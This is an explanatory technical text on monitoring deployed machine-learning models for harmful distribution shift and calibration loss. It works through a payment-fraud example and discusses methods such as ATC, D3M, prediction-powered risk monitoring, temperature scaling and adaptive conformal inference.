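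The test separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then monitored it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurred digits and digits crossed by zigzag lines didn't consistently trigger the alarm, but digits shifted in position did, although a person would probably find those the easiest to read. In a separate simulation, conformal test martingales, described in the previous section, behaved similarly during slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift.

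### Using the model's own confidence

While the company waits for labels, it can estimate performance from the model's scores. If a score of 0.4 means a 40% chance of fraud, 200 flagged payments with that score should contain about 80 frauds. If the scores of the other 9,800 payments add up to 20, the model should have missed about 20 frauds, so its estimated recall is 80%. This method, called confidence-based performance estimation, needs no labels once the scores are calibrated.

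However, the scores have to be calibrated on the new payments, and calibration on the reference data does not ensure that. After the card leak in the earlier example, the model raises 279 flags a day. If every flag still scores 0.4, the company expects 112 frauds among them, but there are 160.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, note that deep networks are seldom calibrated on data from a new source. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), therefore uses labeled reference data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the model's error rate on that data. The share of new predictions below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data.

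For the fraud model, confidence can mean the estimated probability that a decision is correct, which is the score for a flagged payment and one minus the score for any other. The model makes 140 errors on 10,000 reference payments, so ATC sets the level just above the 140 least confident decisions. If 210 of tomorrow's 10,000 decisions lie below it, the estimated error rate is 2.1%. The decisions below the level need not be the wrong ones, but for the estimate to be accurate, their number must still match the number of errors after the shift.

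Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and language datasets with several kinds of shift, including artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of old test sets and subpopulations absent from training. They report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Some of those methods need labels from several other shifted datasets to learn how accuracy relates to a measure of distance from the training data, while ATC needs labels only from the original source.

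These results are encouraging for shifts that make inputs visibly harder, because a network tends to be less confident about a noisy photograph. Fraud can change without lowering the model's confidence, because fraudsters look for payments that the model confidently accepts. In the earlier concept-drift example, the model misses 45 more frauds a day, but the mix of payments and the scores stay the same, so ATC would still estimate 140 errors when there are 185.

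### Predicting where the model fails

A second model can learn to predict the first model's errors. This may be easier than the original task, since the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input that the first handles badly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) builds a sequential test on this idea. The researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, name credit scoring as a field where labels come too late.

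Amoukou and colleagues use the second model only to rank inputs by predicted error. Putting the predicted errors into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas in place of the real ones would be simpler, but the predictions are usually poor, and their average can be far off after a shift. On labeled data, they search for a pair of thresholds, one for the actual error and one for the predicted error, such that at most 20% of the inputs above the predicted-error threshold fall below the actual-error threshold. Among the pairs that meet this limit, they choose the one that catches the largest share of high-error inputs.

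The monitor measures the fraction of new inputs that the second model selects. It subtracts the rate of false selections in the labeled data and margins for sampling error, and treats the remainder as a lower bound on the rate of high errors. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the rate of high errors in the labeled data plus a tolerance. The lower bound uses a confidence sequence, so the company can check it continuously.

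The false-alarm guarantee assumes that, averaged over time, false selections are no more common in use than in the labeled data. Suppose the fraud company uses a crude selector that picks every flagged payment. In the reference data, 120 of the 200 daily selections are errors and the other 80 are false selections, since those flags were correct. After the card leak there are 279 selections a day. Subtracting 80 gives a lower bound of 199 errors, but the true number is 159 (119 false flags and 40 missed frauds). The bound fails because the leak doubled the number of correct flags, and therefore of false selections. The 20% limit would rule out this selector. The limit reduces the damage when the assumption fails, but the guarantee still depends on the assumption.

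Amoukou and colleagues tested the assumption on data about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health. They removed most examples of one subgroup from the training data, then gradually reintroduced them in the monitored data. The share of false selections almost always stayed below 25% but sometimes reached 40%.

Across more than 7,000 such shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simple version detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second model was often weak, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. The two methods' results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers judged each method by what it would have detected with the true errors, so the two had different lists of harmful shifts.

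Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained a separate income classifier for each US state on 2014 census data and monitored it on other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The simple version detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. An alarm was therefore good evidence of harm, but the absence of one was weak evidence that a shift was harmless, since the method missed about half of the harmful shifts.

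### Disagreement between models

Several models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar ones, the training data no longer determine the answer, and the models may differ. A monitor can measure this without labels. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use it in a method called D3M:

1. Train a neural network with a probabilistic last layer. Its average output gives the main prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions for the same inputs.
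2. Take a batch of held-out inputs, draw many sets of alternative predictions and find the set that differs most from the main predictions. Record the share of inputs on which it differs. Repeat this for many batches to learn the normal range.
3. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if the result is above a level that only 10% of the reference batches exceeded.

For example, the most different set may normally disagree with the main model on at most 6 of 50 inputs. If it disagrees on 11 of 50 new inputs, the monitor raises an alarm. D3M doesn't need the training data after release, which helps a hospital that may not keep patient records next to the model. An earlier method, Detectron, needs that data and must also fine-tune models during monitoring.

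Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M, Detectron and a version of MMD with a learned kernel on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall: heart-disease records from different hospitals, newly collected photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, and tissue images from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method detected the change. The permitted false-alarm rate was 10%, so a detection rate near 10% is no better than chance.

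| Data | Inputs per batch | D3M | Detectron | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 9% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 89% | 97% | 42% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 99% | 96% | 69% |

D3M is roughly competitive with Detectron, but less consistent. On batches of 50 heart-disease records, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. D3M also depends on a setting that controls how varied the alternative predictions are. If this is set too high, D3M may raise an alarm for every shift, harmful or harmless.

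The researchers also monitored a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 14 days. When they trained it on data from before 2018, its performance barely fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained it only on patients aged 18 to 52 and monitored it on data with growing numbers of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

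D3M tests each batch separately, so at the 10% level, a company that tests one batch a day gets a false alarm every ten days on average. Its theory assumes that the correct answer for a given input never changes, which rules out concept drift. If all the alternative models learned from last year's payments that small grocery purchases are safe, they will agree that such purchases are safe even when a new fraud uses them.

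### A limit on all label-free methods

Confidence, predicted errors and disagreement all miss this fraud, as would any other statistic computed from unlabeled payments alone. Suppose two companies have the same model, reference data and mix of new payments. Recall is 80% at the first, where nothing has changed, but 55% at the second, where thieves have moved to payments that the model scores as low risk. The companies differ in p(y | x), the probability that a given payment is fraudulent, but p(x) is identical, and any given stream of unlabeled payments is as likely at one company as at the other.

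Any label-free estimator uses only the reference data and the unlabeled stream, so it produces the same range of answers at both companies. An estimate of 80% recall is 25 points too high at the second company, where the true recall is 55%. An estimate of 67.5% is off by 12.5 points at both, which is the smallest worst-case error any single answer can achieve. Likewise, a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at the first company has only a 5% chance of detecting the failure at the second.

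Suppose we know the full distribution of the labeled reference data and the distribution of the new inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that these determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if they leave just one possible p(y | x) there. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data. They acknowledge that this limit applies to their own method too. Its good results come from shifts where its assumption roughly holds.

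### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

Under pure covariate shift, p(y | x) stays the same, so this assumption is enough to identify the accuracy. The company weights each labeled reference payment by p_new(x) / p_ref(x), as WATCH does, and uses the weighted average loss to estimate the current risk. But this works only for kinds of payment that appear in the reference data. If the company starts to accept a new payment method, it has no old examples to reweight.

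Assuming pure label shift also works. In the reference data the model flags 80% of frauds and about 1.2% of honest payments. If F of the day's 10,000 payments are fraudulent, the expected number of flags is

0.8 × F + 0.012 × (10,000 − F)

On a day with 279 flags, F is about 200, the correct number after the card leak. The company can then reweight the reference payments by the new shares of fraud and honest payments to estimate precision or any other measure. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses the same assumption to detect changes online without labels. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues more generally that a monitor without labels can detect other kinds of shift besides covariate shift if suitable assumptions hold.

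Assuming the wrong kind of shift gives a wrong estimate with no warning. In the first section's example, foreign electronics purchases rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a day, which either covariate shift or label shift could explain. Suppose 90 of the model's 140 daily errors fall on these purchases. The estimate is then about 148 errors a day under covariate shift and about 181 under label shift. Garg and colleagues construct a similar case to show that a method that is right under one assumption must be wrong under the other.

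Knowledge from outside the data can help the company choose between explanations. A report of stolen card numbers makes label shift more likely, and a holiday makes covariate shift more likely. The company can also store its daily estimates and compare them with the true results once the labels arrive. Over time this shows which assumptions have worked for past shifts, though they may not hold for the next one.

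### Adding a few true labels

A small number of prompt labels can do what no amount of unlabeled data can. The company might phone a random sample of cardholders and ask whether they made the payment. The sample alone is enough for the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, but if it is small, the bounds are wide. Prediction-powered risk monitoring narrows them by adding the predictions of a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk as follows:

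risk = average predicted loss on unlabeled data + average of (true loss − predicted loss) on labeled data

The first term uses the second model's guesses in place of labels. The second term measures the error in those guesses and corrects for it.

Suppose the company has raised 1,000 flags in five days and phones the cardholders for 100 of them. The cardholders report that 72 of these flags were false, while a second model had classified 68 of them as false. The second model classifies 66% of the other 900 flags as false. Correcting that percentage for the difference found in the phoned sample gives an estimated share of false flags of 66% + (72% − 68%) = 70%. If the second model was right about 90 of the 100 phoned flags, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the phone calls alone. Without the second model, the company would need about 160 calls to get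 the same standard error.

This estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the second model is, because the labeled sample shows how biased that model is. The false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the kind of shift or the quality of the predictions, but it needs some true labels at every step, from the same distribution as the unlabeled data. If the company can reach only certain kinds of customer by phone, the correction will be wrong for the others.

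Poor predictions can still slow detection. The combined estimate can range more widely than an ordinary loss, and the confidence sequence has to allow for that. The method beats using labels alone only if the predictions reduce the variance enough to offset this wider range. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the predicted losses in both terms by a weight learned from recent data, which shrinks when the predictions are uninformative.

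They tested the method with one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs at each step. In one experiment they added more and more noise to photographs, until the classifier's risk passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm around step 760, and the test that used only labels raised one around step 800. An unsupervised monitor, from research on models that update themselves in use, raised no alarm during the experiment.

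Another experiment involved monitoring a small language model as it answered increasingly difficult questions. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came around steps 500 and 530. Using a better second model brought a useful but modest improvement, with the average alarm at step 509 for the weakest one tested and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1. The experiments allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and lowering that probability would lengthen the delays.

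For the payment company, random phone calls are much better at measuring precision than recall. Normally only 20 of the 9,800 unflagged payments a day are fraudulent, so if the company called 500 random customers about these payments, it would find one missed fraud on average. After the drift that lowers recall to 55%, it would find about three, and the increase could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 calls, the company would expect to find about 4 before the drift and 13 after it, a clear difference that it would learn of in days rather than two months.

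## Keeping probabilities and prediction intervals calibrated

The company can estimate its overall error rate by phoning cardholders, but it decides on each payment separately, treating the model's score as the probability of fraud. If a score of 0.12 no longer means a 12% chance of fraud, the company makes wrong decisions even when the model still ranks payments correctly.

### Measuring calibration

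A fraud model is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(fraud | score = p) = p

For models that choose among many classes, researchers usually apply the definition of calibration to confidence, the probability that the model gives to its chosen class. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

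Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to rank. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, which in fraud detection is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Halving every score from a calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged, but the scores are then half the actual fraud rates.

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. The company groups payments into bins by score and plots the observed share of fraud in each bin against the average score. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

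ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed share in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of payments in bin b and n the total. Suppose that every flagged payment scores 0.40 and every other payment 0.002, which is calibrated on a normal day. Then the card leak from the first section doubles fraud:

| Group | Payments | Average score | Observed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 279 | 40% | 57% |
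| Not flagged | 9,721 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The scores of flagged payments are 17 percentage points too low, but the ECE is only 0.7 points because 97% of the payments are in the other bin. When events are rare, it is better to compute the ECE for the flagged payments alone.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest payment:

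Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Unlike the ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that true probabilities give the best expected score. A useless model that scores every payment 0.01 has an ECE of zero, the same as the fraud model on a normal day, but its Brier score is 0.0099, compared with 0.0068 for the fraud model. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about the ECE and includes it only because it is popular and intuitive. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of correction methods, relies on proper scores for a similar reason. It measures how much each method reduces calibration error and how much it damages the model's predictions.

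The Brier score has a weakness of its own as a monitoring signal, because it depends on how common fraud is. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on the overall fraud rate. Resolution measures how far the model separates risky payments from safe ones, and reliability is the squared calibration error. After the card leak, the Brier score rises from 0.0068 to 0.0117. Stale calibration accounts for 0.0008 of the increase. The rest comes from the higher fraud rate, and correcting the scores would not remove it.

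### Small windows and hidden subgroups

Binned estimates exaggerate calibration error when a window contains few labels. Suppose the company sorts one day's 200 flags into ten bins of 20, and each flag has a true 40% chance of being fraud. The observed fraud share in each bin then has a standard deviation of 11 points. Because the ECE averages the absolute gaps, chance deviations in different bins can't cancel, and a perfectly calibrated model shows an ECE of about 9 points on average. With four weeks of flags, the average ECE is still 1.7 points.

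Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, also warn that the choice of bins influences the expected calibration error (ECE) and makes it sensitive to small test sets. The company can allow for this by simulating outcomes from the model's own scores many times, computing the ECE each time, and raising an alarm only if the real ECE exceeds nearly all the simulated ones.

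More data won't reveal errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose 1,000 payments have a score of 0.10, and half are domestic with a 5% chance of fraud while half are foreign with a 15% chance. Overall, 10% are fraudulent, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal even though the score is wrong for every payment. To find such errors, the company has to draw a separate diagram for each group it cares about, which leaves fewer labels per bin.

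The same example shows how covariate shift can break calibration. If the foreign share of these payments drops from 50% to 20% and the chance of fraud within each group stays the same, the fraud rate at a score of 0.10 falls from 10% to 7%.

### The cost of stale probabilities

Suppose blocking a good payment costs the company 10 and missing a fraud costs 100. For a payment with fraud probability p, the expected cost of blocking is 10 × (1 − p) and the expected cost of letting it through is 100 × p. Blocking is cheaper when p exceeds 10/110, or about 0.09.

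Suppose a payment has a score of 0.12 but its true probability has fallen to 0.05. From the score, the company expects blocking the payment to cost 8.8 and letting it through to cost 12, so it blocks. At the true probability, blocking costs 9.5 and letting it through would cost 5, so the company loses 4.5 by blocking. With 50 such payments a day, it loses 13,500 over the 60 days before the first labels arrive.

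Scores that are too low cause the opposite mistake. After the card leak, a payment with a score of 0.06 has a true fraud probability of about 0.11. The company lets it through at an expected cost of 11.4, although blocking it would cost 8.9.

An error changes a decision only if it puts a payment on the wrong side of the cut-off. A payment whose probability has risen from 40% to 57% should still be blocked, because both values are above the cut-off. For this company, the calibration error for scores between 0.05 and 0.15 is therefore more informative than the overall ECE.

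### Temperature scaling and related corrections

Engineers can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. The correction works on the logits, the raw outputs z that the model converts into probabilities. In temperature scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues made popular, the engineers divide every logit by one number T, the temperature:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

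Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a single positive number, T, before the softmax. T is set to the value that gives the lowest log loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct class), on held-out labeled data. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Suppose a two-class model is right 75% of the time when its confidence is 90%. The logit for 90% is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Dividing it by T = 2 gives about 1.1, the logit for 75%, which corrects the confidence.

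Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were mostly overconfident. They attribute this partly to training, because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one network from 16.5% to 1.3%. On a collection of news articles, it cut ECE by only about half, from 8.0% to 4.1%.

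These results assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. A temperature reflects how confidence related to accuracy in one sample. If blurred photographs reduce the two-class model's accuracy from 75% to 60% but its raw confidence stays at 90%, the right temperature becomes 5.4. With the old temperature, the model's adjusted confidence is still 75%.

For a change in the fraud rate, no temperature works. The card leak roughly doubles the odds of fraud for every payment. A score of 0.10 should become 0.18, which needs a temperature of about 1.5, while a score of 0.60 should become 0.75, which needs about 0.4. Platt scaling has a second parameter that solves this:

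logit(new score) = a + b × logit(old score)

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 0 and b = 1/T. For the card leak, the company needs a = 0.7 and b = 1. When statisticians fit the same equation to check an existing model, they call a the calibration intercept and b the calibration slope. Isotonic regression is even more flexible because it can fit any non-decreasing step function from old scores to new ones.

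### Calibration under shift in image and click models

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained networks on images, text and advertising clicks, then tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. In the click data, they replaced categorical features with random values at increasing rates, much as category codes appear and disappear in a live system.

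Besides temperature scaling, they tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. The networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the averaged confidence. The table gives the ECE across the altered datasets.

| Altered data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
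| CIFAR-10 photographs, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet photographs, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet photographs, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertising clicks, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Advertising clicks, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

On the photographs, temperature scaling still helped, but much less under stronger distortion. On the clicks, it gave a worse ECE and Brier score than no correction. This result is more worrying for the payment company, because its data resemble the clicks more than the photographs. Ensembles had the best Brier score on the clicks at most levels of shift, though their ECE was no better than an uncorrected network's. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of an ensemble's benefit.

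*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image architectures were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly cancelled the underconfidence, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the image distortions grew stronger. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the recent models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

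Correcting such a model can make its calibration worse on shifted data. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one recent network, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6% on ordinary photographs. It raised the ECE of another, EVA, on distorted photographs by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest severity and 3.4 at the highest. The correction had removed an underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift.

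This pattern may depend on training with huge collections of similar photographs. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to images of skin lesions, calibration error rose with classification error, as it had in older networks.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested 420 models on eight image tasks with realistic shifts, including changes of scanner, hospital and patient population. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated texture photographs to the data used to fit the calibration correction. About one for every ten ordinary images was a reasonable amount. With these photographs added, standard temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift.

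However, improving calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary data. For ensembles, the extra images often worsened calibration even on the shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying standard temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging. They also found that models built on large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, regardless of the correction used.

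### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads an answer and outputs a probability that it is correct. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted corrections to such probabilities on one task, such as school mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarization. They tested 1,176 transfers across eight tasks and 13 judges, mostly small open models. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new task.

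The comparison changes the method as well as the data, and each test used only 24 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. It still suggests that a few labels from the new conditions help more than a careful fit to data from the old ones. The payment company would need far more than 16 labels, because a random sample of 16 payments contains no fraud 85% of the time.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a change in accuracy indicates that calibration has failed. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different language model wrote the answers. They proved that two new tasks can have the same scores and the same change in accuracy while the calibration error is zero on one and 50 points on the other. A company that monitors accuracy therefore still has to monitor calibration.

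### Clinical risk models

Medical risk models tested on patients from another hospital or a later period often still rank patients well but lose their calibration. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports one example, a model that predicts whether thyroid cancer will resist radioactive iodine. At external validation, the model had an AUC of almost 0.90, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.30, so a ninefold difference in predicted odds between two patients corresponded to only about a twofold difference in actual odds.

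Predicted probabilities can also be too moderate. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, models predicting death in intensive care had calibration slopes between 2.8 and 3.5 on four databases. At those slopes, a twofold difference in predicted odds corresponded to a roughly seven- to twelvefold difference in actual odds.

Sometimes only the intercept needs to change. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. The aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in one cohort and 9.7% in another. The researchers attributed the model's miscalibration to this difference and re-estimated only the intercept. The payment company needs the same correction after the card leak.

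### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, or an interval, that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It uses the nonconformity scores from the section on detecting changes in the data. Suppose that the payment company forecasts its total fraud loss for each day:

1. Choose a permitted miss rate α, say 10%.
2. Collect the forecast errors of 99 past days that played no part in fitting the forecasting model, ignoring whether they were too high or too low.
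3. Sort them and take the 90th smallest, say 3,000 euros.
4. For a new day with a forecast of 20,000 euros, report the interval from 17,000 to 23,000.

If the 100 days are exchangeable, the new day's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing the true loss. This holds however inaccurate the forecasting model is, but an inaccurate model produces wide intervals.

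This guarantee is an average over all cases. A rule that labels every payment "honest" covers the true label 99% of the time but never covers a fraud. To guarantee coverage of frauds, the company would have to set a separate threshold using past frauds only.

The guarantee also fails when the data change. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and a new kind of fraud doubles their spread. The interval is still plus or minus 3,000 euros, but its coverage drops from 90% to 59%. Under pure covariate shift, reweighting the old data, as the WATCH method does, can restore the coverage, but only if the weights are accurate.

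### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the intervals from their own misses. At each step t the method uses a working miss rate α_t in place of the target α. After learning the outcome, it updates the working rate:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and the step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each covered outcome raises it by 0.0005, so nine covered outcomes cancel one miss.

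The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If α_t falls below zero, the method reports an interval that contains every possible value. This can't miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the method reports an empty set, which always misses, so α_t falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates then gives, after T steps,

|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (T × γ)

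With these settings and α_1 = 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T, which guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 outcomes. Payments reach that number in less than two days, but daily forecasts take almost 50 years.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. For the volatility of Fannie Mae shares, the coverage of fixed intervals fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while that of adaptive intervals stayed close to 90%. In the election test, they ordered the counties by time zone to imitate election night. The coverage of fixed intervals dropped each time results from a new time zone arrived, while that of adaptive intervals again stayed close to 90%.

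A method can have correct average coverage and still produce uninformative or unreliable intervals. One that reports every possible value nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage but is useless. Coverage can also be 50% for foreign payments and 94% for the rest, which averages about 90% if a tenth of payments are foreign. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the average-coverage guarantee as weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, in exchange for allowing arbitrary shifts. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage at a single step is close to the target on average, but only under a simplified model of the data in which shifts are small.

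A larger step size γ corrects the intervals faster but makes them less stable. After the spread of the forecast errors doubles, the intervals miss the outcome on 41% of days. With γ = 0.005, the method takes about ten weeks to bring this down to 25% when outcomes arrive immediately. With γ = 0.05 it would take about a week, but three misses in a row would push the working rate from 10% to below zero and make the next interval infinitely wide.

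Label delay makes this worse. The method assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes among the open problems. If the company applies each update 60 days late, the method makes no corrections for the first 60 days. For the next 60, its updates are still based on misses from before the first correction, so it overshoots. With γ = 0.005, the working rate falls below zero around day 125 on average, and the intervals become infinitely wide.

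### Monitoring calibration in use

The simplest calibration monitor compares the number of frauds that occurred with the sum of the scores. After the card leak, the scores of a day's payments add up to about 131 expected frauds, but 200 occur, a ratio of 1.5. Estimating this ratio takes fewer labels than a full diagram, but the ratio can hide large errors. In the earlier example where thieves switch from large payments to small ones, fraud stays at 100 cases a day, so the ratio stays at 1 even though the high scores are now too high and the low scores too low. The slope would reveal this error, because higher scores no longer go with more fraud.

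For intensive-care models, *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability* recommends checking the slope, the intercept and this ratio every quarter on recent patients, and refitting Platt scaling when any of them falls outside a preset tolerance. This schedule is untested advice. For the payment company, a window with a fixed number of labeled frauds would be better than a fixed period, because the number of frauds determines how noisy the estimates are.

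If the company wants to check after every label, it can use a betting test like the one for exchangeability. Suppose that all flagged payments score 0.40. For each label, the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

1 + 0.7 × (y − 0.40)

Each fraud (y = 1) multiplies her wealth by 1.42, and each honest payment (y = 0) multiplies it by 0.72. If each flag has a 40% chance of being fraud whatever the earlier outcomes were, the factor averages 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that her wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. After the card leak, when 57% of flags are fraud, her wealth typically reaches 100 after about 75 labels. The flags arrive within a few hours, but their labels take 60 days.

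No real model is perfectly calibrated, and with enough data this test raises an alarm over even a tiny deviation. The company can tolerate small deviations by betting against a fraud share of at most 45% instead of exactly 40%, but detecting the leak then takes about twice as many labels.

To get labels for payments it would normally block, the company could let through a random 5% of them, which is ten a day. At a fraud probability of 40%, letting a payment through costs 40 on average and blocking it costs 6, so the experiment costs an extra 340 a day. Four weeks would give 280 labels, enough to estimate the share of fraud among flagged payments to within about 3 percentage points (one standard error).

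When a monitor raises an alarm, the smallest sufficient correction is usually the safest, because each extra parameter needs more labels. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a paper on diabetic kidney disease, proposes adjusting the intercept and slope first, then retraining part or all of the model if that isn't enough.

Recalibrating on late labels can also do harm. Suppose the card leak lasts 30 days and the labels that reveal it arrive only after it has ended. If the company then doubles the odds of fraud for every payment, it will give a payment with a true fraud probability of 5% a score of 9.5% and block it. The company could instead estimate the new fraud rate from the number of flags, as the previous section showed, and adjust the intercept the same day, but this works only if the change is label shift. Afrin and Shihab prove that without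 some assumption of this kind, no method that uses only unlabeled new data can guarantee calibration.

### Models that are never recalibrated

There is little evidence on live systems that are never recalibrated, and the closest substitute is to test an old model on later data. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* did this with a Polish registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death, 15 differed significantly between the earlier and later periods. The model still ranked later patients by risk as well as before, and its calibration slope stayed near 1, but its intercept shifted and it predicted too many deaths. The changes in individual factors had partly cancelled out, so re-estimating the baseline risk would have corrected most of the miscalibration.

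How well calibration holds up over time also depends on the type of model. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients. Models built from many decision trees had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93, so their predictions had become slightly too extreme. These errors are mild compared with those of models used at a different hospital from the one where they were developed.

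Such figures may not be typical, because many studies don't report calibration. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a systematic review of models for patients with type 2 diabetes, found the reporting too inconsistent to combine the results. Where researchers did check calibration at validation, they often found errors large enough to matter clinically.

A correction that is fitted once and never updated can make a model's probabilities worse than leaving them uncorrected. This happened in the click data of Ovadia and colleagues, and for the EVA network under severe distortion. A company that can't keep a correction up to date should compare the corrected and uncorrected scores on its most recent labels before continuing to use the correction.

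## Detecting individual anomalous inputs

A model whose scores are right on average can still be badly wrong about one payment that resembles nothing in its training data. Suppose a faulty terminal sends the payment company a payment of 4 million euros with the currency field empty. Because this is only one payment in 10,000, the daily shares barely change and the population-level drift tests described earlier do not detect it. Conversely, when the share of high payments rises from 20% to 30%, the population has clearly changed, but each payment is still of a familiar kind.

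To detect out-of-distribution inputs, a monitor has to evaluate each input individually as it arrives. It computes an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Most detectors work with an already trained model, and they differ in which part of the model they use to compute the score.

### Scores for a single input

The simplest anomaly score is the model's confidence, or maximum class probability. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, but unfamiliar inputs can also get high values. For example, the probabilities from a classifier of cats, dogs and horses must add up to 1 even for a photograph of a lorry, and the network may well give one of those classes 0.99.

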